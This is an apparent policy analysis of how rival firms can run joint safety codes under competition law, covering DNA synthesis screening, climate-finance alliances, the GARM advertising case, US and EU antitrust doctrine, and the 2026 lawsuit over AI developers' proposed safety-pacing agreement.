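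*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that gene synthesis costs have fallen by more than a factor of ten in nearly two decades. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA because synthesis costs had fallen. A supplier that skips screening therefore has a bigger price advantage than it would have had in 2009, at least in percentage terms.

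### From 80% of capacity to "a majority"

At the launch, the five founders said they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* also puts the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80%, but more recent descriptions are vaguer. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the consortium has "a majority" of the global market, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says it has the majority of capacity.

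These figures don't all measure the same thing, so they can't show exactly how much coverage the consortium has lost. But it had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). If membership more than quadrupled without increasing the consortium's share, much of the industry's growth must have happened outside it. The original 80% also counted only gene-length DNA. Most suppliers at the time sold shorter pieces, which the first protocol and the first government guidance mostly didn't cover.

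Cheaper synthesis let new suppliers enter the market in many countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. China has no national screening policy, although BGI and Tsingke, two of its major suppliers, belong to the consortium.

Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesiser to make DNA on site, and then may not need to order from a supplier. The manufacturer can vet the buyer when it sells the machine, but it has to judge years of later use from that one sale, as a chip supplier does. It can check individual jobs only if it builds screening into the machine.

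Membership doesn't guarantee effective screening either. Companies must show they can screen before they join, but EBRC found that the consortium, unlike the smelter programme, required no retesting afterwards. Researchers who tested suppliers, including members, found that many filled orders they should have stopped, though the consortium called the study misleading. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies in 2024 and found that screening methods varied widely, which they attributed to a lack of standardised oversight.

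Publicity is a risky way to punish DNA suppliers with weak checks, because naming them also tells dangerous buyers where to go. BankTrack doesn't have this problem when it names a bank that finances a bad dam. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want policies to preserve some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. If the public can't learn which suppliers fail, somebody else has to test suppliers and penalise the ones that do. Sentinel Bio, where the three work, also wants more than 80% of suppliers of DNA and benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

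### Free software for small suppliers

Small suppliers can now get screening software for free. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, compares orders with a database of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted. This keeps the customer's design confidential and prevents anyone from reading the dangerous sequences in the database. Its developers also aimed to save experts' time by fully automating the process and minimizing false alarms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, launched in 2024, offers a free, open-source screening program.

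Shared software spreads the cost of building a screening system, much as a shared smelter audit spreads the cost of inspection. A supplier can use it without joining the consortium. But the software checks only the order, so each supplier still has to find out who its customer is, and an honest laboratory may have to prove that it is legitimate to several suppliers.

A common list of approved customers would help, and some people asked for one when the US health department was writing its first guidance in 2010. The department decided this would be impractical because suppliers would have to share their customer lists and someone would have to update the combined list constantly. In 2004 the geneticist George Church had proposed a central clearing house that would look for related orders at other suppliers. Respondents raised the idea of government lists again in 2020, with both pre-approved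 and restricted customers. Smelter audits avoid the problem of sharing customer lists because thousands of buyers can use a list of a few hundred smelters without revealing anything about their own customers.

### Why members asked for a law

Free software reduces the cost of screening, but a supplier still loses revenue when it refuses a sale. Companies that screen have therefore supported rules that would also bind their competitors. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the American biotechnology companies Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed bills to require screening, but such support from industry is relatively rare.

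AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* openly argues that companies that meet the standard would gain a commercial advantage, while those that refuse would lose access to the world's largest market. A large supplier can also spread the cost of compliance over more orders than a small one. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench the biggest companies, and suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market for outside screening services would reduce that risk. The members' complaint about competitors that don't screen may still be valid, but their self-interest is a good reason to look closely at any standard they write.

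### Reaching outsiders through research grants

A government can bind suppliers that never joined the code by setting conditions for their customers. In 2006 a US advisory board recommended requiring recipients of federal funding to buy from suppliers that comply with screening rules. The 2010 guidance remained voluntary. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found that most suppliers followed it anyway, but argued that a funding condition would give them a much stronger incentive because federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of their American customers.

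In the invented example of three suppliers, screening cost a supplier 9 a year if it was the only one to screen, including 6 in lost sales. If an outsider must bear that cost to keep its federally funded customers, screening pays when those customers bring in more than 9 a year. The threshold is higher if the outsider also serves buyers that members turn away. A supplier with no federally funded customers loses nothing by continuing not to screen.

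The first such condition came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Starting on 26 April 2025, the resulting 2024 framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers certified their own compliance, and no agency had yet produced the promised tests. Nine days after the start date, President Trump signed an order to replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* stated only that a new version would follow. Epstein and colleagues report that some researchers no longer knew which rules applied to them.

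The replacement was due in August 2025 and came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also test the suppliers. The companies that run the software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend only on a supplier's willingness to report its own customer. New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

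The penalties apply to the buyers. An institution can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control where their staff buy DNA. Responsible Care and the Equator Principles never had a comparable sanction.

But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and nothing requires a supplier that serves both federally and privately funded customers to screen them all, according to NTI. In the example, such a supplier could keep its federally funded customers and still earn the 6 from unsafe private ones. Some suppliers will probably find it simpler to screen every order. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will push them to do so. The policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and NIST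 may not get enough money for its new work.

Foreign suppliers that want to sell to American grantees must meet the same conditions. The United States accounts for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think its rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That estimate seems optimistic for a funding condition alone, since drug companies are among the main buyers and many of their purchases involve no federal money.

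### Rules for the whole market

Most other measures are still voluntary or unfinished:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US funding policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| UK guidance (2024) | Suppliers and users in the UK | Voluntary |
| ISO 20688-2 (2024) | Makers of double-stranded DNA that adopt it | Voluntary |
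| EU Biotech Act | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the US | Pending |

The UK guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. ISO 20688-2, an international quality standard, requires suppliers to screen orders, identify the customer and check that the order fits what they know about them. If several governments accepted certification to this standard, a supplier could use one certificate in all of their countries and avoid the duplicate audits that tin smelters may face.

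The European proposal would go much further than the American funding policy. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. A supplier could no longer avoid the rules by choosing customers without public funding, although it could still sell outside the EU.

In January 2026, US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would make the Department of Commerce list the sequences that suppliers must look for. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants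 the sponsors to combine them early in the next Congress into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines.

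## Climate-finance alliances: joint standards that broke up under antitrust pressure

The US government has helped the DNA suppliers' code by steering federally funded researchers towards companies that screen. But US state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) were hostile to alliances of insurers, banks and asset managers that promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They warned members that making such promises together might break antitrust law. Many of the largest members left before any court had ruled on the question.

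### What the members promised

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance both started in 2021 with United Nations backing. Asset managers, which invest other people's savings, had a similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. All three aimed for net zero by 2050, meaning that people would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add.

The promises covered the companies that members did business with, as well as the members themselves. Insurers committed to bringing the emissions of the businesses they insured down to net zero (Wilkes, 2023) and to discussing the transition with their most polluting clients (S&P Global). Banks had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C (Washington Examiner, *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*). Asset managers' pledge covered their investment portfolios.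 It affected which companies they invested in and how they voted as shareholders, but not which customers they accepted, because their customers are the savers and pension funds whose money they manage.

A portfolio target doesn't specify which customers a member must refuse. Suppose an insurer's ten clients together emit 100 units a year, 40 of them from one coal company. The insurer could cut the total by 40% by dropping the coal company, or by persuading all ten clients to cut emissions by 40%. The Equator Principles set conditions for each project, so outsiders can at least ask whether a particular loan met them. It is much harder to say that any one sale broke a portfolio target.

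### Twelve insurers left in under three weeks

In January 2023 the insurance alliance published its first protocol for setting targets. Munich Re, Zurich and Hannover Re left that spring. Then, on 15 May, 23 Republican attorneys general wrote to members, demanding documents about their commitments to work with other insurers (Utah Attorney General, 2023). They threatened legal action and blamed the climate push for higher insurance costs and "record-breaking inflation" (quoted in PYMNTS).

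Swiss Re left a week later, the fourth company to go (Rives, 2023). AXA, Allianz, Scor and Sompo confirmed their departures the same week, and on 26 May the Lloyd's insurance market and the Australian insurer QBE followed. By 1 June the alliance had lost 12 of the 28 members it had when the letter arrived. It closed in April 2024.

### The banks loosened their rules and still disbanded

The banking alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The six largest US banks left in December and early January. Singapore Law Watch (2025) attributes the early departures to fear of antitrust lawsuits, and reports that departures sped up once Trump took office. Canadian banks followed the American ones, according to ESG Dive (2025).

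In April 2025 the alliance tried to keep its remaining members by dropping the requirement that they all align with 1.5°C. Its new guidance gave banks more flexibility (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), but more large banks left. In August the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. They agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October. Banks can still use the guidance without making any commitment.

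The asset managers' group survived in a weaker form. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, and the group suspended its activities soon after. In October, the group stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

### Texas v. BlackRock

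The attorneys general never sued the insurers or the banks over their alliances. But in November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three asset managers that own large stakes in competing American coal producers. The states claim that the three used their shares to press the producers to mine less coal, and that this raised the price of coal. In the complaint, the states treat membership of climate groups as "substantial evidence of a horizontal agreement" (an agreement between competitors), according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*.

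When the same investors own several producers, they can gain from an output cut that lowers revenue at the company making it. Suppose four equal coal companies supply a market, and the price rises by 1.5% for every 1% fall in total output. If one company cuts its output by 10%, total output falls by 2.5% and the price rises by 3.75%. That company's revenue falls by about 7% (0.9 × 1.0375 = 0.93), while its rivals' revenue rises by nearly 4%. The four companies' combined revenue rises by about 1%, so an investor with equal stakes in all four gains, while one who owns only the first company loses. If all four cut output by 10%, each company's revenue rises by 3.5% (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035).

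A safety code normally costs its members money, whereas the agreement the states describe would have worked like a cartel. The asset managers may not have wanted higher coal prices. Their public statements were about the climate, and the states reply that concern about the climate doesn't excuse an illegal deal.

On 22 May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, backed the states' reading of the law in a statement of interest, a brief from a government that isn't a party to the case. In particular, they argued that investors who use their shares to push for lower output can't rely on an exemption meant for passive shareholders.

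The judge allowed the main claims to go ahead on 1 August 2025. At that stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. He pointed to the firms' decisions to join climate groups within the same period, their similar public commitments, and their votes against coal company directors over climate disclosures. He also treated their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign that they had agreed to act together.

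But the court acknowledged that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, that the circumstantial evidence was "a close call", and that the states might never prove their case, according to ESG Today. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that joining a climate alliance is illegal, though it shows that joining one can help draw a firm into years of litigation.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it must not urge companies to cut carbon emissions, threaten to sell its shares to influence them, or take part in any organisation that requires climate commitments from its members. It also had to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a broader code for investors.

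BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the lawsuit. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss claims based on higher electricity bills, arguing that electricity buyers are too far removed from coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed the request in April, and the judge doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

### GARM closed 19 months before a judge dismissed the case

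Advertisers also had a joint standard. In 2019 their trade body, the World Federation of Advertisers, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to keep adverts from appearing next to harmful content. Advertisers buy space from websites, so GARM's members were vetting their suppliers, as phone makers do with smelters.

In August 2024 Elon Musk's social media company X sued the federation and several advertisers. X claimed that they had organised a boycott after Musk bought the company in 2022 and had withheld billions of dollars. GARM shut down two days later because it couldn't afford to fight the lawsuit, according to *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024).

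Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit in March 2026. She wrote that X hadn't described an antitrust violation, even if the advertisers had organised a group boycott. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, she reasoned that X hadn't claimed the advertisers meant to help one of its rivals take over the market, and that they had decided only where to spend their own money, without trying to stop anyone else from advertising on X. Another federal judge in the same district dismissed a similar suit by the video site Rumble, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong place.

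GARM had already shut down by the time of the ruling. In July 2026 the federation settled with X and promised not to revive GARM or create anything like it (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*). X's appeal against the advertisers continues, and in August the Justice Department sided with X (MediaPost, 2026, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*).

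The appeal could at least change the reasoning. The American Antitrust Institute, a research group that supports neither side, argues that Boyle confused whether the boycott harmed competition with whether X's losses were of a kind that allows a private company to sue. It thinks X's losses were of that kind but takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition.

### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

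The FTC set conditions for approving Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of IPG, a competing agency that buys advertising space for brands. Under the final order of September 2025, Omnicom can't withhold advertising from a publisher because of the publisher's political views unless an individual client asks it to (FTC, 2025).

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of agreeing on a common "brand safety floor" through GARM and another trade group. Websites that fell below the floor, for reasons that included "misinformation", risked losing all advertising. All three agencies settled at once, and Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, settled later.

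Here the FTC objects to the common standard itself. It argues that ad agencies should compete over how well they protect a client's brand, and that a shared minimum deprived advertisers of a choice between standards. A similar complaint could be made about almost any joint code, although most codes don't involve political speech.

Under its settlement, WPP can still make its own business decisions and follow a client's list of websites to avoid. But the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars it from agreeing with another agency to limit business with a publisher over its news or political content. WPP also can't offer one client's list to another if the list is based on political views or journalistic standards. Each client therefore has to pay for its own vetting, which is the duplication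 a joint code is supposed to avoid.

WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and the court approved the order without a trial. The order and Vanguard's settlement show the terms each company would accept to end its case, but not what the states or the FTC could have proved.

### "Our members decide for themselves"

The alliances and their members mostly defended themselves by saying each firm made its own decisions. The insurance alliance wouldn't comment on its members' "individual independent actions", and the advertisers' federation said companies were free to accept or reject GARM's standards. The brands that X sued added that the complaint didn't identify who had agreed to do what, or when and where.

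The states answer that the firms made their individual decisions after publicly promising each other to pursue the same goal. In September 2023 Tennessee's attorney general led 22 states in warning another net-zero group that its members' "coordinated commitments" might break the law (Tennessee Attorney General, 2023). On this view, a firm can set any climate target but can't coordinate it with competitors. The Texas judge provisionally accepted a version of this argument when he treated similar commitments as possible evidence of an agreement.

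Giving members more freedom makes it easier to defend an alliance by showing that they acted independently. But even when this defence works, that freedom makes it easier for a defector to ignore the standard. The net-zero alliances gave members a lot of freedom and still attracted legal threats.

### Why did the members leave?

The legal risk was real, even though no court has found any of the net-zero alliances illegal. Experts told S&P Global in 2023 that firms should take it seriously, and Vanguard's settlement later showed that a case could cost millions before trial. Because of defense costs, a firm may leave an alliance that would probably win in court. In the invented example of three suppliers, the code raised each one's yearly earnings from 88 to 93. A 5% chance each year of a lawsuit that costs 100 to defend would cancel that gain (0.05 × 100 = 5), even if the supplier was certain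 to win.

Politicians could also punish members without going to court. A 2021 Texas law bans state bodies from contracting with companies that the state considers hostile to fossil fuels. Texas kept BlackRock on its blacklist until the summer of 2025, a few months after the company left the asset managers' group (Bernd 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*). Texas kept suing BlackRock even after taking it off the list. Insurers were even more exposed, because states are their main regulators in the US. Industry executives and former officials told Wilkes that this was why the attorneys general succeeded.

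The timing of the banks' exits fits both political pressure and a fear of lawsuits. The largest US banks left within about two months of Trump's election, which didn't change antitrust law but did change who would enforce it. The two explanations are just as hard to separate for insurers, because the officials who threatened to sue them belonged to the same state governments that regulated them.

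There is less evidence that members left because they no longer wanted the commitment. Wells Fargo dropped its 2030 and 2050 targets, but the other five major US banks kept theirs after leaving, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Swiss Re, Lloyd's and QBE also said they remained committed to sustainability. If strict targets had been the main problem, the banking alliance's looser rules should have prevented more departures.

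It is easy to retain a target that nobody enforces, though. The Sierra Club considers the banks' targets too weak and says they have kept financing new fossil-fuel projects. The banks may never have wanted a commitment that would force them to give up profitable customers. That would help explain why they left so quickly, since membership improved their reputation but brought in little income, and even a modest threat was enough to outweigh that benefit.

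## What competition law lets rival suppliers agree on

The insurers and banks that left the net-zero alliances feared Section 1 of the Sherman Act, though no court ever applied it to them. The 1890 law bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Taken literally, this would outlaw most business, because even a farmer who promises his wheat to one mill can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints, and judges have been working out which restraints are unreasonable for more than a century.

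### Refusing a buyer alone and refusing one together

Section 1 covers only agreements, so the legal risk begins when rivals screen buyers together. A supplier that screens alone faces little risk under Section 1, because the Supreme Court confirmed in United States v. Colgate (1919) that a firm acting alone can generally choose its own customers. However, screening alone is the most expensive way to screen.

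Rivals can reach an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded Mattel, Hasbro and other toy makers to withhold popular toys from warehouse clubs, which were undercutting its prices. Each maker went along on the understanding that its competitors would too. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had agreed to boycott the clubs.

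That ruling is a problem for safety codes. In the hypothetical example of three suppliers, each promises to keep the code only as long as the others do, which is good evidence of an agreement. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), plaintiffs have had to describe facts beyond similar behaviour that suggest a real agreement, because rivals often react to the same events in the same way.

Anyone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can claim three times the loss, and a court can make one member pay the whole amount. In the example, the code earns each supplier an extra 5 a year. If refused buyers proved that they had lost 10, the damages would be 30, and a single supplier might have to pay all of it, which is six years of its gain from the code.

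### When a boycott is illegal outright

Courts mostly use one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement, such as price fixing between rivals, without examining its effects. Under the rule of reason, they weigh the agreement's effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. The choice of test often decides the case. The law professor Michael Carrier found in 2009 that 97% of rule-of-reason cases had ended at the first step because the plaintiff hadn't shown the harm.

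A group boycott can fall under either test. The closest precedent for a blacklist of buyers is the case of the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members designed and made women's clothes. In the 1930s they agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, circulated the names of offenders and fined members that supplied them. Its members sold more than 60% of women's garments in the higher price range, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because they were threatened with being cut off. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the boycott. The Court refused to consider whether the Guild's methods were reasonable, and added that the boycott would not have been justified even if copying had been unlawful in every state.

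In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer had twice failed to get the American Gas Association's safety seal for its ceramic gas burner. The association, whose members included both gas companies and burner makers, ran the tests. The manufacturer claimed that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them. Gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone using the burner. The Supreme Court held that the refusal could be illegal per se and let the suit go ahead, without deciding whether the claims were true. The testing was probably harmless in itself, but the refusal made the burner useless to buyers.

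The Court has since narrowed the per se rule for boycotts. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits, roughly $10,000 a year. The Court said a plaintiff who wants the per se rule must first show that the group has market power or controls something firms need to compete. A year later, in a case about dentists who withheld X-rays from insurers, it observed that judges had generally limited the per se rule to boycotts in which firms with market power cut off suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor.

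### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price for a job, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, even under the rule of reason. Under that test, judges consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but can't consider whether competition itself is bad. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would come close to repealing the Sherman Act, because so many products can hurt people.

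The Supreme Court also said in NCAA v. Alston (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, that worthy social aims don't excuse a restraint of trade. In 1993, however, a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider social benefits in a case where several universities had jointly decided how much financial aid to offer each student. But the universities also argued that their agreement widened students' choices, which is a benefit to competition.

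Product safety standards are usually lawful because they help buyers. Someone choosing a heater wants one that won't explode and can't easily test it at home, so a reliable safety label makes the market work better. A chip code would protect other people from the buyer, which makes it harder to describe as improving what the buyer gets. Its members would have a stronger case if they argued that shared vetting lowers costs, prevents fraud or helps them avoid breaking export law.

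Firms can also misuse a worthwhile standard. In Allied Tube (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic conduit in its model code, which many states copy into law. The steel firms recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by four votes. A jury awarded a plastic conduit manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, before trebling. The steel firms argued that they were immune because they had only been trying to influence legislation, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Court also said that private safety standards deserve more lenient treatment when they rest on expert judgment and the procedures keep interested firms from biasing the result.

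### Four routes that lower the risk

The closest precedent for shared vetting of buyers is a plan for shared vetting of suppliers. The Fair Factories Clearinghouse planned a database in which clothing brands and other companies would share audits of working conditions in the factories that supplied them. It asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. In 2006 the department replied that it did not intend to challenge the plan. Members would decide separately whether to buy from a factory and would not exchange prices or similar information. They could also save money by not auditing the same factory twice.

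Suppliers could instead run their code through a standards body. Under a 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, courts must judge the body's standards and certification work by the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from it. To qualify, the body must be open and balanced, give participants due process, allow appeals and work by consensus. The law doesn't protect participating companies, which is a serious gap when they sell the product.

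Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims. The president or a delegated official must find that conditions may directly threaten national defence, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the purpose. Officials then supervise the meetings and keep records. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this law to let medical suppliers coordinate pandemic supplies. A plan to keep chips away from hostile armies would probably fit the law better than a plan to reduce the risks of AI in general.

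The last route is a legal requirement. If the government forbids a sale, each supplier has to refuse it, and none needs an agreement with its rivals. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, as some DNA suppliers have done. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the law the companies seek would hurt their competitors.

| Route | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from private lawsuits |
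|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says it doesn't currently intend to sue | None |
| Standards body under the 2004 law | Rule of reason for the body | Single damages against the body, but not its members |
| Section 708 agreement | A defence for actions that follow the agreement | The same defence |
| Legal requirement | No agreement between rivals is needed | No agreement between rivals is needed |

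Official encouragement is a much weaker defence than a legal requirement. In Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but that the commitments are voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the chip company Nvidia was also at the meeting and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Until it does, a company probably can't use the accord to defend an agreement with its rivals, given the ruling in Socony-Vacuum.

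### Europe's safe harbour for sustainability standards

The EU bans agreements between firms that restrict competition, but it exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefits, the restriction must be necessary, and the firms must still compete. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how this applies to sustainability agreements. They are more helpful to suppliers writing a code than anything the American agencies have published.

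The Commission says it has little concern about databases of suppliers or distributors with good or bad practices, provided that nobody has to buy from or sell to the firms listed. It also offers a safe harbour for common standards, if they meet six conditions:

- Any competitor can take part in setting the standard.
- Firms that don't want to take part don't have to comply.
- Members can apply stricter rules of their own.
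- Members share sensitive information only where the standard requires it.
- Outsiders that meet the standard can use it, including any label.
- The standard doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else its members have no more than 20% of any affected market.

A chip code could probably meet the last condition because it would raise prices very little. If vetting a $10 million order costs $5,000, it adds 0.05% to the price. But the code would also need a sustainability aim, which for the Commission includes aims such as protecting the climate and human rights. A standard to keep chips from a government that uses them to persecute a minority might qualify, while one aimed at preventing cyberattacks or unsafe AI would be hard to fit within that definition.

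The Commission also counts benefits to society only if the people who enjoy them largely overlap with the consumers in the affected market. Customers for AI chips are mostly companies, but a chip code could protect anyone. Under its 2023 guidance, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counts benefits to all UK consumers when it assesses climate change agreements, but it doesn't extend this approach to other social aims. Firms can discuss a green agreement with the authority beforehand, and it doesn't expect to fine those that followed its advice in good faith. A similar service for safety agreements would be useful and wouldn't require a new exemption.

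### American guidance is out of date

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In those guidelines, issued in 2000, the agencies said they would rarely challenge a collaboration with 20% of the market or less. They were working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and don't appear to have published them by early December. A company planning a joint code therefore has to rely on old cases, business review letters written for other industries, and its lawyers' guesses about how current officials would treat the code.

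### Amodei's waiver and Buist v. Anthropic

In September 2026 several AI developers ran into this uncertainty in public. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and admitted that some of this would be "legally challenging". He thought the government wouldn't have to join the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

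The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all responded favourably. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption to start. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Buist v. Anthropic). They claim the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers got less for their money. They are suing on behalf of subscribers nationwide and want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

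The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Stan notes that they don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They don't need to, because under Professional Engineers even real safety concerns don't justify an agreement to restrain competition.

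Several executives praising the same essay is still thin evidence of an agreement. It isn't clear what each company promised to do, or by when. The weeks of joint work that OpenAI confirmed could matter more. The case is weak if the companies compared ways to test models, but much stronger if they discussed release dates.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult because it is hard to say how good a chatbot would have been if its maker had worked faster. By November, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "everything is happening faster", which suggests that any plan to slow down had not succeeded. The case appears to have had no ruling by early December. A buyer that chip suppliers had jointly refused could more easily prove its losses, because it could point to the unfilled order.

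### Suspicion of an exemption

Three days before the lawsuit, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that they want barriers against new competitors, but said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, so their request may have gone well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver.

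Congress doesn't look like an easy route either. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed its own structure for safety talks.

The EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI mitigates risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*), but Amodei blames commercial competition for a race to the bottom. Both could be right about different risks, since competition may push a company to release a model too early but may also give customers a safer company to switch to. A senior American official was more open to persuasion, and said that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety work before judging it.

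The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, and suggested prompt business review letters or FTC advisory opinions. One thought a standards body might be enough under current law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. A third objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and officials would then face demands to weigh many other social aims. The Chamber chose the panel, so it isn't a survey of the profession, but its members came from across the political spectrum.

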